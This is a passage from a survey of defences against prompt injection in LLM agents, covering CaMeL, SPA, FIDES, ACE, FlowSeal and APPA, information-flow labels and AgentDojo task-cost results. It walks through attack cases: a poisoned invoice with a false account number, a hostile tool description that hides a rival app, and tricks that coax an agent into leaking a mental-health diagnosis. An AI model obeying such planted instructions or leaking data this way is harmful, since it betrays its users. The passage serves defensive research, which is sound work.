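In Willison's original design, the controller would use whatever address the quarantined model returned, even an attacker's. CaMeL's interpreter gives every value a capability, which here means a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it. Anyone could have written the email, so `message` has an untrusted source. The interpreter derived `address` from `message`, so `address` has the same source. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies don't already cover that address, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

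Each policy is a Python function that receives the requested tool call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy can also check recipients against the list of permitted readers, as in FIDES.

The design also helps privacy because the planner sees only the user's request, so the company hosting the planner's model never receives the emails or files. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's computer. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison admits that he has trouble with such rules himself, even after two decades in application security.

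### How capabilities differ from lattice labels

CaMeL's capabilities contain much the same information as the labels on Priya's and Marco's emails. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) models the capabilities as a lattice with two parts, a set of sources and a set of permitted readers. CaMeL differs mainly in how it decides whether to allow a tool call.

A pure lattice system applies the same rule to every call, comparing the label on the data with a fixed label on the tool. CaMeL runs a separate function for each tool, which allows more specific rules. In a banking agent that Garby and colleagues built in a similar style, the policy for sending money requires that the recipient be trusted and be allowed to read the amount, subject and date. The second condition depends on who the recipient is, so a fixed label on the tool could not express it. But the protection depends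 on every function being correct, because no general rule catches the mistake if a developer forgets to check an argument.

Garby and colleagues also found a gap in how CaMeL tracks capabilities. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL blocks this implicit flow, since the email's arrival would reveal that the balance is high. But a program can carry the same information in a variable. It sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless the balance is high. CaMeL updates capabilities only in the branches that run, so when the balance is high, `rich` is still marked as public. CaMeL then allows a later line that sends the email if `rich` is true.

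An injected email could not add these lines to the program, because the planner never reads the email. But the planner could write something similar by mistake, and CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every leak. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer checked the proof. As is standard, the guarantee does not cover what an observer may learn from whether a program finishes.

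### SPA's six kinds of step

SPA checks the entire plan before running any of it. Its planner writes the plan as a list of steps in a custom language that has only six kinds of step.

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | Loads a result stored during an earlier request |
| Tool | Calls a tool; no other step can act on the outside world |
| Quarantined model | Has a model without tools turn text into data of a specified format |
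| Display | Shows something to the user |
| Condition | Tests a value and runs one of two lists of steps |
| Loop | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

The language has no arithmetic, the planner cannot define functions, and each condition is a single comparison. Later steps cannot use a value created inside a branch, which also prevents the leak through `rich`. These limits let a checker determine from the plan alone what data each step depends on.

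Every value has a confidentiality label *C* and an integrity label *I*. In SPA, a higher integrity label means that the data is more trusted. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ⊑ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ⊑ *I*(*s*)

Data can go to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that secret and the data is at least as trusted as the destination requires. For each tool, the developer sets how secret the data it receives may be, how trusted the data it acts on must be, and the minimum restrictions on its results.

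The checker goes through the plan in order. For a step with inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, it calculates

*ℓ*(step) = *pc* ⊔ *ℓ*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

This is the join of the inputs' labels and *pc*, the program-counter label, named after the part of a processor that tracks the next instruction. Like the running program's label in Fenton's machine, *pc* records what determined whether the step would run. It starts as the label of the user's request. Inside a branch, the checker combines it with the label of the data that the condition tests, and inside a loop, with the label of the collection.

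Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel order 1042 if the supplier's latest email says delivery will be late. The cancellation's only argument is the order number, which came from the user. But whether the cancellation happens depends on the supplier's email, so *pc* is untrusted inside that branch. If the cancellation tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan. Control-flow integrity alone would have allowed the plan, because the planner wrote the branch in advance.

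Checking a plan before it runs prevents the agent from stopping halfway through a task because a later step breaks the rules. However, the check can't take account of what the tools will return. If the developer has marked the email tool's results as untrusted, even a message from a close colleague counts as untrusted. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so its policies can use facts that weren't available when the planner wrote the program.

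When a tool call breaks the rules, SPA ends the request without running the plan. The planner doesn't get another try, so that it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passes. If only a display step breaks the rules, SPA hides the forbidden item and shows the rest.

CaMeLoT, which adds a check of the whole plan to CaMeL, does allow revisions. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent needs approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. Without the added check, CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the plan, finds one without the approval, and describes it to the planner, which can then add the missing step. The agent has not yet read any tool results, so an injection in them cannot affect the revision.

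### An invoice stored on Monday and paid on Tuesday

Many agents keep results from one request for use in another, so an attack planted during one request can take effect in a later one. In the main example in *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember its details. An attacker has put their own account number and a hidden instruction on the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

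| | Ordinary agent with memory | Fixed plans without labels | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The planner reads the invoice, including the hidden instruction | The planner never sees the invoice | The planner never sees the invoice |
| Stored overnight | The text of the invoice | The payment details | The payment details, with an untrusted label |
| Tuesday | The planner reads the stored text and may obey the instruction | The planner writes a correct plan to pay the invoice | The planner writes a correct plan to pay the invoice |
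| Result | The attacker may get this payment or cause other harm | The attacker gets the payment | The checker rejects the plan |

Fixing the plan in advance protects against the hidden instruction but not against the false account number. On Tuesday the plan only needs to retrieve the stored details and then call the payment tool with the account number and amount, as the user asked. Without labels, the interpreter would carry out both steps and pay the attacker, even though no model had followed the attacker's instruction.

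In SPA, the retrieve step restores the label that the details received on Monday. As in FIDES, the account number would have remained untrusted even if the quarantined model had extracted it. The payment tool requires trusted data, so the plan violates the flow rule and the checker rejects it before any money moves.

Tuesday's planner can refer to the invoice without reading it because SPA stores a description with each result. The description gives the data's format, the purpose of the step that produced it, what the data represents, and which request it came from. The planner wrote the purpose and what the data represents on Monday, before the agent opened the invoice, so the attacker could not hide an instruction in either. The description can be wrong for the same reason. If the file had turned out to be a delivery note, Tuesday's planner would still see it described as an invoice.

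SPA would also block payment of a genuine invoice that arrived the same way. It would do so even if the user typed in the correct account number, because the amount would still come from the invoice and SPA applies the same integrity requirement to every argument in a call. This strictness is the main reason turning on the label checks reduced SPA's task completion rate on AgentDojo from 53% to 29%.

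A system could instead set a different requirement for each argument, as FIDES allows. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an automatic log of a failed software test. The agent may use a file path from the log to select the file to change, once trusted code has checked the path. It can also quote the log in a comment, but the log may not determine which tool it uses or count as approval for the change. For the invoice, the system could take the amount from the document after a check but require the account number to come from a trusted list of suppliers.

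### Hiding tool descriptions from the planner

A planner that never sees a tool's results usually still reads the tool's description, which may come from a hostile owner. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack through such descriptions on IsolateGPT, which keeps applications in separate contexts but lets its hub read all their descriptions. A user wanted the fare for a journey and had two ride-hailing applications, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out of any plan for calculating fares. The planner followed it, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare, with no sign that MetroHail's was missing.

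ACE's planner reads only the user's request and invents the applications it needs. To summarise a file, for instance, it might plan to use a document loader and a text summariser, and specify each one's inputs and outputs. ACE then looks for installed applications that can do these jobs. A model compares one invented application with one installed application at a time, so QuickRide's description cannot affect whether MetroHail matches. If several combinations are possible, ACE prefers one that needs fewer permissions.

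ACE also checks the finished plan against a lattice before running it. For example, ACE rejects a plan that loads the user's bank details and emails them if the email application is cleared only for personal data, not financial data. The user has to label the data sources.

An application with a false description can still be chosen for a job it will do badly or dishonestly. Matching can also fail when the plan calls for a tool that doesn't correspond to any installed one. With its best pair of models, ACE found the right application in 82% of 1,054 test cases. SPA offers the same method as an option, but matching failed in about three-quarters of the runs that used it.

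### Unpredictable tasks and several agents

A planner that cannot see results has to prepare for everything that might happen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. When they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan consisted of alternatives that went unused in any one run.

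While such a plan runs, a quarantined model answers questions that the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and each answer determines which branch of the plan the agent follows. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's site without departing from its plan. A policy can require a trusted recipient for an email, but policies for clicks are harder to write because a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

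*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the same difficulty with web browsers and notes that earlier systems used small sets of tools with known effects. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) suggests making plans more reliable by testing and correcting the program on invented data before the real run. Because the invented data is trusted, the planner can correct its mistakes without reading anything an attacker wrote.

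A fixed plan can also fail to protect data when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each used CaMeL, with no policies on tool calls. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. That agent got the applications from a database agent, had them summarised, and put the summary into a written request to a messaging agent. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents kept it in variables, as CaMeL requires, but the messaging agent's planner treated it as part of its user's request and wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and to an outside address.

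Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions but sees only variables in place of the data, and the data keeps its capabilities as it moves between agents. In broader tests, the attack success rate was 12.9% for agents without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and zero when they also kept instructions and data apart.

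## Who may release information when the principals do not trust one another?

Fixing a plan in advance protects an agent only if the request behind the plan is safe to obey. Most defences against prompt injection assume that it is. Costa and colleagues trust every user message. *SPA* treats the user's query as the task the agent is authorised to perform, and does not cover attacks that users type themselves. Developers train models on a similar assumption. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out that training on human preferences usually reduces them to a single score, which cannot represent two users who want different things.

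Suppose two departments, Engineering and Marketing, compete for the same budget and share a scheduling assistant. Someone in Marketing asks it to email her the subjects of Engineering's meetings next week. The request comes from a user and contains no outside text, so a defence against injection would not flag it. If the company's calendars count as trusted, the rule for sending email that Costa and colleagues used in their tests would also permit the disclosure, because it assumes that the user intended it. That assumption is correct here, but the information belongs to Engineering.

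### Trust relative to a principal

With two users, "trusted" has to mean trusted by a particular person, and the program around the model has to track who wrote what. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that the text alone cannot show who wrote it. The proof compares two runs in which the model reads exactly the same words, but only the first run's author has permission for the action that follows. A fixed rule based only on the words must give the same answer both times, so it either allows an unauthorized action or refuses a legitimate one.

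Their system, Conflux, records the author of everything the model reads. Let *D*(*a*) be the set of principals recorded as having influenced an action *a*, and let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that the organisation's access-control system currently permits *u* to take that action. Conflux allows *a* only if the set is known, contains at least one principal, and satisfies

*P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *D*(*a*)

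For example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the repair status from a report that Ben wrote. Both influenced the update, so both need permission to make it. The program doesn't have to check whether Ben's report is malicious, because Ben can't use the agent to do anything he couldn't do himself.

This rule is as cautious as taint tracking, since reading one message from somebody who lacks permission is enough to block the action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many ordinary tasks it would still allow. Their AgentDojo runs covered only tasks that read data, although the rule also governs actions such as changing a record. Deciding who may see information that several parties contributed to requires a record of what each of them permits.

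### The decentralised label model

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed such a record for parties who distrust one another. The reader sets described earlier show who may see a piece of data, but not who imposed the restriction, so a program can't tell whose consent would lift it. In the decentralised label model, a label is a list of policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner permits:

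{Alice: Bob, Carol; Dan: Carol, Erin}

A person may read the data only if every policy permits it. Here only Carol may read it, because Dan's policy excludes Bob and Alice's excludes Erin. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result carries all the policies of both.

An owner may add readers to its own policy or remove the policy, but it can't touch anyone else's. As Myers and Liskov (2000) explain in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, a program that acts for some of the owners may relabel data from *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>2</sub> if

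*L*<sub>1</sub> ⊑ *L*<sub>2</sub> ⊔ *L*<sub>A</sub>

where *L*<sub>A</sub> contains a policy with no readers for each principal the program acts for. In other words, every policy in the old label must either remain in force in the new one or belong to somebody who has given the program authority to relax it.

In their main example, a man named Bob prepares his taxes with a firm's software. The software combines his income data with the firm's secret database, so its intermediate results have the label {Bob: Bob; Firm: Firm}, and neither party may read them. The software acts for the firm, so it can remove the firm's policy from the finished tax form. Bob can then read the form, but the firm can't, because the software can't remove Bob's policy.

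### Revealing a free hour but not the reason for a busy one

The scheduling assistant can use the same method. Suppose that on Tuesday at ten Engineering is interviewing candidates to replace a manager and doesn't want Marketing to know. The assistant compares the two calendars and finds that both are free at two. In the table, E stands for Engineering and M for Marketing.

| Data | Label | Who may read it |
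|---|---|---|
| Engineering's calendar | {E: E} | Engineering |
| Marketing's calendar | {M: M} | Marketing |
| The shared free hour | {E: E; M: M} | Nobody |
| The hour after Engineering's release | {E: E, M; M: M} | Marketing |
| The hour after both releases | {E: E, M; M: E, M} | Both departments |

Engineering's release lets only Marketing see the hour, because the hour also reveals something about Marketing's calendar and Marketing hasn't yet agreed to share that. Each release applies to a copy of the result. Engineering's calendar keeps its original label, so the interview stays private.

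However, the labels don't limit what the result contains. If a model wrote "Tuesday at two, after Engineering's interviews", the sentence would get the same label as the hour alone, so the same releases would also reveal the reason. The assistant should therefore release only a value from a fixed list of hours, like the time slots in Jacob and colleagues' meeting agent. Santos-Grueiro describes a stricter version for controlling actions, in which trusted code checks a value such as a time interval and approves it for one field of one action. The same restriction could keep a reason out of a calendar invitation.

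If the assistant always returns the earliest shared hour and nothing else, Marketing still learns that Engineering is busy at every earlier hour when Marketing is free. Marketing could eventually discover all of Engineering's busy hours, though not the reasons, by blocking out different hours in its own calendar and asking again. Myers and Liskov note a similar risk that Bob could learn about the firm's database by studying many tax forms, and they suggest that the firm charge more for each form than the information in it is worth. A scheduling assistant could limit the number of requests.

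### Robust declassification

An owner's control over releases is of little use if someone else can decide when the program exercises it. For example, a persuasive message from Marketing might cause an assistant that acts for Engineering to release the subject of a meeting. Robust declassification rules this out. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) defines it as a condition under which attackers may learn some confidential information but cannot influence whether to disclose it or what to disclose.

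Earlier versions of the condition assumed a single attacker. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, consider an auction with sealed bids, where Alice worries that Bob will trick the program into opening her bid early, or into revealing her credit card number instead of her bid. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both have reason to worry about the auctioneer. Each of them has a different view of who the attacker might be, so Chong and Myers require a release to be safe from every principal's point of view. For every principal *p*, and every *q* who in *p*'s view gains access through the release, they require

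*q* ∉ writers(*p*, decision) and *q* ∉ writers(*p*, data)

Here writers(*p*, *x*) is the set of principals who, in *p*'s view, may have influenced *x*.

Formally, everyone's trust counts, but the condition affects some principals more than others. In this model, a principal ignores policies set by owners who have no authority to act for it. If *p* ignores all the policies on some data, then in *p*'s view anyone could already read it, so releasing it gives nobody new access and the condition holds automatically. The views of the owners whose policies the release relaxes therefore matter most. When the assistant shows Marketing something from Engineering's calendar, the condition depends mainly on whether Engineering trusts the people who influenced the release.

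The scheduling assistant fails this standard because Marketing influences both the decision to release, by making the request, and the data released, which depends partly on Marketing's calendar. Yet finding a shared hour is the assistant's job. Engineering can permit the release through endorsement, in which the program checks that a request asks only for a free hour within the next two weeks and then treats the request as trusted. Chong and Myers give the example of a customer who pays a fee and chooses one of two files to download. The seller endorses the choice because either file is acceptable.

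Strict robust declassification does not allow this. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that enforcing it requires banning endorsement, because endorsed data may influence later releases. Chong and Myers use a weaker condition, qualified robustness, in which an attacker can influence a release only through explicit endorsements. The protection then depends on the checks made before each endorsement. An attacker must also be unable to trigger an endorsement. In the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed, endorsing data has no effect if untrusted input determined whether the program reached that step. Engineering would need to set up its check in advance as a standing rule, so that no message from Marketing could activate it.

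### FlowSeal and its three kinds of recipient

Many assistants leave these decisions to the model's instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how an outsider can get around such instructions without prompt injection. In one of their scenarios, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife Emily wants. An existing defence instructs the agent to check the identity of anyone who requests information and to wait for Mark's consent. It works well against an attacker who impersonates Mark. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks in which the agent doesn't recognise that anyone is requesting information:

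- Emily creates a shared page about supporting Mark and leaves a section blank for Jane's professional notes. The agent fills it in.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks for help cleaning up the records. The agent deletes the false ones, which shows Emily that the rest are true.
- Emily sends a message asking for the one-word reply "completed", while a shared page asks for the details. The agent doesn't connect the two.

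The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the model and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It divides recipients into three groups. Trusted recipients, whom the data's owner has approved, may receive anything, while untrusted recipients, such as known phishing accounts, receive nothing. Everyone else is unknown, and a second model checks what the agent proposes to send them. This model's input is limited to the relevant protected records and the proposed text, and it outputs "safe" or "blocked". When it blocks a message, the agent can ask the owner to authorize the disclosure.

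The researchers ran each attack three times on 105 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The table shows the average share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the data's owner | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Blank section in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Cleaning up a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

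For the last attack, the paper also gives a figure of 38.5% without FlowSeal. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7% of items past a different model-based defence and none past FlowSeal.

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of tasks that required no private information, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative. But when the owner was willing to consent to disclosure, agents with FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the requested records, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to agents with FlowSeal asking for consent less often. A company whose employees regularly need to share records might find these missed disclosures harder to accept than an occasional leak.

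The researchers prove that protected information can reach an unauthorized recipient only if the second model wrongly answers "safe". Emily can't talk to that model directly, but she can influence the text it reads, so FlowSeal does not fully meet the standard of robust declassification. A secret spread over several harmless-looking messages might also get through. The tests excluded prompt injection, and the formal model has only one data owner, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle two departments that keep secrets from each other.

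### Who should decide?

FlowSeal lets a model approve most messages and asks the owner about the rest. Other systems give more authority to an administrator or to the person using the agent, and there is a good argument for each choice.

The argument for letting the owner decide is that the owner bears the loss if a release is a mistake. Myers and Liskov add that parties who distrust one another have no universally trusted authority to decide for them. For data with several owners, *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) proposes listing, for each protected action, the groups of principals whose joint approval is enough to authorize it. Releasing the shared free hour would need approval from both departments, and passing on a message would not count as approving it. However, owners may not answer. In the FlowSeal tests, owners ignored all authorization requests by default, and the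 agent completed no tasks when the researchers made the content check block everything.

A company owns much of the information its employees handle, so an employee's consent may not be enough to release it. This is a reason to let an administrator decide. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt take authority from the permissions an organisation already maintains, and treat consent as a separate requirement that cannot replace permission. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing administrators' policies in the databases, so that the policies do not depend on how developers build each agent. But an administrator who runs the calendar system doesn't necessarily have the right to reveal why an employee is seeing a doctor. Two companies that share an agent may also have no administrator in common.

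Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue for asking the user, because a request rarely contains every fact that bears on a decision and even a perfect model cannot supply the missing ones. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined, 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up, and none asked users to label data by how much they trusted it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and that people have clicked through more than 90% of some browser security warnings.

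That evidence comes largely from products in which the user owns the files or has the right to share them. In a shared assistant, the user may want someone else's secret, and a person in Marketing should not be able to release Engineering's calendar by clicking "approve". *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a reply to the user as a disclosure like any other, which the user alone cannot authorize.

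A model can judge meaning better than fixed rules can, and it can review repeated requests without fatigue. When Shim and colleagues made FlowSeal's content check approve everything, leaks in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. Together with the results from the version that blocked everything, this shows that the model's judgement was useful. *AuthorityLens* (2026) argues that, in coding agents, adding a reviewer model whose approval is also required doesn't let the system do anything new, but increases the number of parties that must act together. The case for using a model is weaker if it can approve a release alone, because an attacker may be able to manipulate it in the same way as the agent, as Wang and colleagues point out.

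Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, can combine all four. A fixed rule, a person or a model may approve an exception, but only within limits the organisation set beforehand, such as which recipients that approver may allow. If an attacker deceives a model acting as approver, the damage stays within that model's limits. Each approval covers one exact tool call and leaves the data's labels unchanged, so the agent can't reuse the approval for a different recipient. *Agent libOS* (2026) restricts releases further by tying them to the content being sent and the versions of its sources. In 1,320 test runs with APPA switched on, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks.

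For the two departments, the limits on release matter more than who applies them. Each department could authorize the assistant in advance to tell the other a single free hour, and ordinary code would check the format. A model could review and block any accompanying message, but it could not approve releasing a meeting's subject. A request for the subject would go to the department whose meeting it was, no matter who typed it.

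## How much task completion does isolation cost?

Rules that stop an attacker from using an agent's tools also block some of the user's own requests, as when SPA blocks payment of a genuine invoice. Researchers estimate this loss by giving an agent the same AgentDojo tasks with and without a defence and comparing the completion rates. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the loss ranged from a few percentage points to more than half of the tasks the unprotected agent could do.

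### FIDES in four environments

Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent running GPT-4o with two protected ones. One used plain taint tracking, with a single label for its whole context, and the other was FIDES, which hides untrusted results in variables. The attacker's message named the tools the agent would have to call. The attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against the protected agents when their policies were on.

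The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column gives results for FIDES with o1, an early reasoning model.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | Plain taint tracking, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
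| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Plain taint tracking halved the average completion rate, and FIDES recovered only about a fifth of the loss. On travel tasks, however, taint tracking didn't lower the completion rate, because many of them use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES did much worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. Most of that loss disappeared with o1.

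Under attack, the unprotected agent's average completion rate fell from 84% to 72%, while FIDES stayed at 50%. Protection therefore lowered the completion rate by 34 percentage points without an attack and by 22 under attack.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues read the logs of the recorded successes and discounted three kinds. In some, the agent requested a harmful call but the policy blocked it. In others, the policies allowed the action because it leaked nothing, as when the agent created a calendar event with no other participants. The rest changed only the wording of an answer, such as by praising a place the attacker wanted to promote. FIDES does not try to prevent this last kind, which could still mislead a user.

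### Where the figure of 6.3% comes from

The introduction to the FIDES paper reports a much smaller loss. With policy checks switched off, the system for hiding and revealing data lowers task completion by only 6.3%. That figure comes from the tests with o1, which the introduction doesn't mention at that point. The paper's results for GPT-4o show a loss of 23.7 points under the same conditions.

| Model | Ordinary agent | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
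|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With its policies enforced, FIDES lowered task completion by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 points with o1. The two earlier figures don't measure this full loss, because FIDES without its policies still let some injections through.

The table also separates two sources of loss. Working with variables lowered task completion by 24 points for GPT-4o and 6 for o1, so a better model can avoid most of that loss. The policies then lowered it by another 11 points for GPT-4o and 17 for o1. A more capable planner gets further with more tasks, so it attempts more actions that the policies forbid.

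### SPA and the value of its label checks

*SPA* tested its fixed plans with and without label checks, using gpt-5.4-nano, a small model from 2026. The checks lowered the task completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero in 949 runs.

The label checks stopped four attacks, all in a single banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and follow its instructions. Without the checks, three of these attacks transferred money and one changed the user's password. The fixed plan had already stopped nearly everything else, so on this evidence the label checks lowered task completion by 24 points while adding very little protection.

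However, the test was a poor measure of the label checks. It used the same attack as the FIDES test, a message with fixed wording that orders the agent to call certain tools, and SPA's planner never reads such messages. An attacker who knew this would instead plant a false account number, which a fixed plan would pass on to the payment tool. Label checks are meant to stop that kind of attack, which the benchmark's standard message does little to test.

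*SPA* also doesn't compare its system with an ordinary agent. The 53% may already include a loss from planning in advance, and some of the resistance to attack may have come from the model itself.

Most of the measured loss came from plans that the checker refused to run. The share of runs that reached execution fell from about 81% without label checks to about 37% with them. The checker rejected about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted results to a tool that required trusted input. The completion rate fell by 25 percentage points in the workspace environment, 29 in Slack and 35 in travel, but only 6 in banking.

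AgentDojo's banking scores can overstate how much an agent completed, because a task can count as complete when the agent has done nothing. *SPA* found that the checks for five of the 16 banking tasks passed on the environment's initial state. If the same was true in the FIDES experiments, plain taint tracking's banking score of 37.5% (six tasks) may include only one task that required any work.

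### AgentDojo-MQ and work spread over several requests

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't show whether an attack planted during one request succeeds during another. *SPA* therefore introduced AgentDojo-MQ, which turns each of the 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests. In one example, the user asks the agent to find a networking event in the calendar and later asks for the email addresses of the people invited.

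The researchers drew a graph for each task, showing which earlier results each step needs. A program then used the graph to divide the task into requests, and GPT-5.4 worded them. The graphs also record which stored results each request should reuse, so the benchmark can score the agent's memory separately from task success. The attacker's text is in place from the start, and AgentDojo's usual checks run after the last request.

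| SPA setting | Completion, one request | Attack success, one request | Completion, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored results, no label checks | – | – | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads only descriptions, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner reads only descriptions, label checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

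Hiding stored results from the planner lowered task completion by only 3.4 points, while the label checks lowered it by 27. The planner could usually identify the result it needed from the description alone. When an earlier request had stored the right result, the planner retrieved it in 95% of cases without label checks and 90% with them. Those rates fall to 80% and 73% if results the agent failed to store are counted as misses.

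Reading the stored results helped in some environments and hurt in others. Task completion rose from 56% to 81% in banking but fell from 70% to 50% in travel. Travel has only 20 tasks, and the planner failed two of them because it wrote its plan in the wrong format.

The 0.2% attack success rate with label checks probably overstates the danger. It corresponds to two runs, and the paper describes two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan. The low rates in the other rows don't justify letting a planner read stored text. *SPA* acknowledges that its attack was not designed to wait in memory and that most of the injected instructions never influenced a later plan.

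### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Isolation reduces task completion much more in some environments than in others, partly because the tasks differ. Data-dependent tasks, in which the next step depends on what the agent finds, are especially hard to complete under isolation. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, FIDES's planner has to read the list, and the policies then block most of the actions the list requires.

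Costa and colleagues classify 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks as dependent on the data. These shares match the results with o1 fairly well. FIDES came within 6 points of the ordinary agent in workspace and 14 in travel, but fell 40 points short in banking and 33 in Slack. In banking and Slack, the share of tasks it completed was close to the share that did not depend on the data (56% and 57%), so a better planner could gain little there under the same rules.

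The match is not exact, because FIDES can finish a data-dependent task if the agent takes no restricted action after reading the data. Agents also sometimes succeed by guessing. In one banking task, the user asked how much a New Year's gift cost. GPT-4o could not see the payment descriptions, but only one payment was dated 1 January, so it gave that amount.

The tasks that isolation blocks are often the ones that attackers exploit most easily. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state the action and all its details, as when a user gives a new home address to put on file. Others state the action but leave the details to a document, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The rest leave the action itself open, as when a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list. Against an undefended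 agent running GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the request was complete, 64% when details were missing, and 88% when the action was open.

When a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file, anyone who can edit that file can choose what the agent does. Some of the tasks that isolation prevents are therefore ones the agent could not do safely by itself. The user may still want them done, for instance when the file is a genuine notice from their landlord.

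### Adaptive attacks on newer models

Ma and colleagues also tested defences against attacks that change in response to failure. Their system starts with known injections and counts how often each succeeds. A language model then suggests why some failed and writes a new version, which the system tries on the defended agent. The system repeats this six times for each target. The attacker sees only the successes and isn't told which defence the agent uses.

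The comparison included CaMeL and ROPE, a newer system designed by several of the same researchers. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, only if its value can be traced to the user. The table combines results from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments and gives attack success rates for the adaptive attack.

| Model | Completion: no defence | Completion: CaMeL | Completion: ROPE | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CaMeL | Attack success: ROPE |
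|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 59.6% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 73.7% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

CaMeL remained effective against the adaptive attack, but it reduced task completion the most of the ten defences on four of the five models tested. The size of the reduction again depended on the environment. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 70% of travel tasks both with and without CaMeL. In Slack, where more of the work depends on what the agent reads, it completed 43% of tasks with CaMeL and 95% without any defence.

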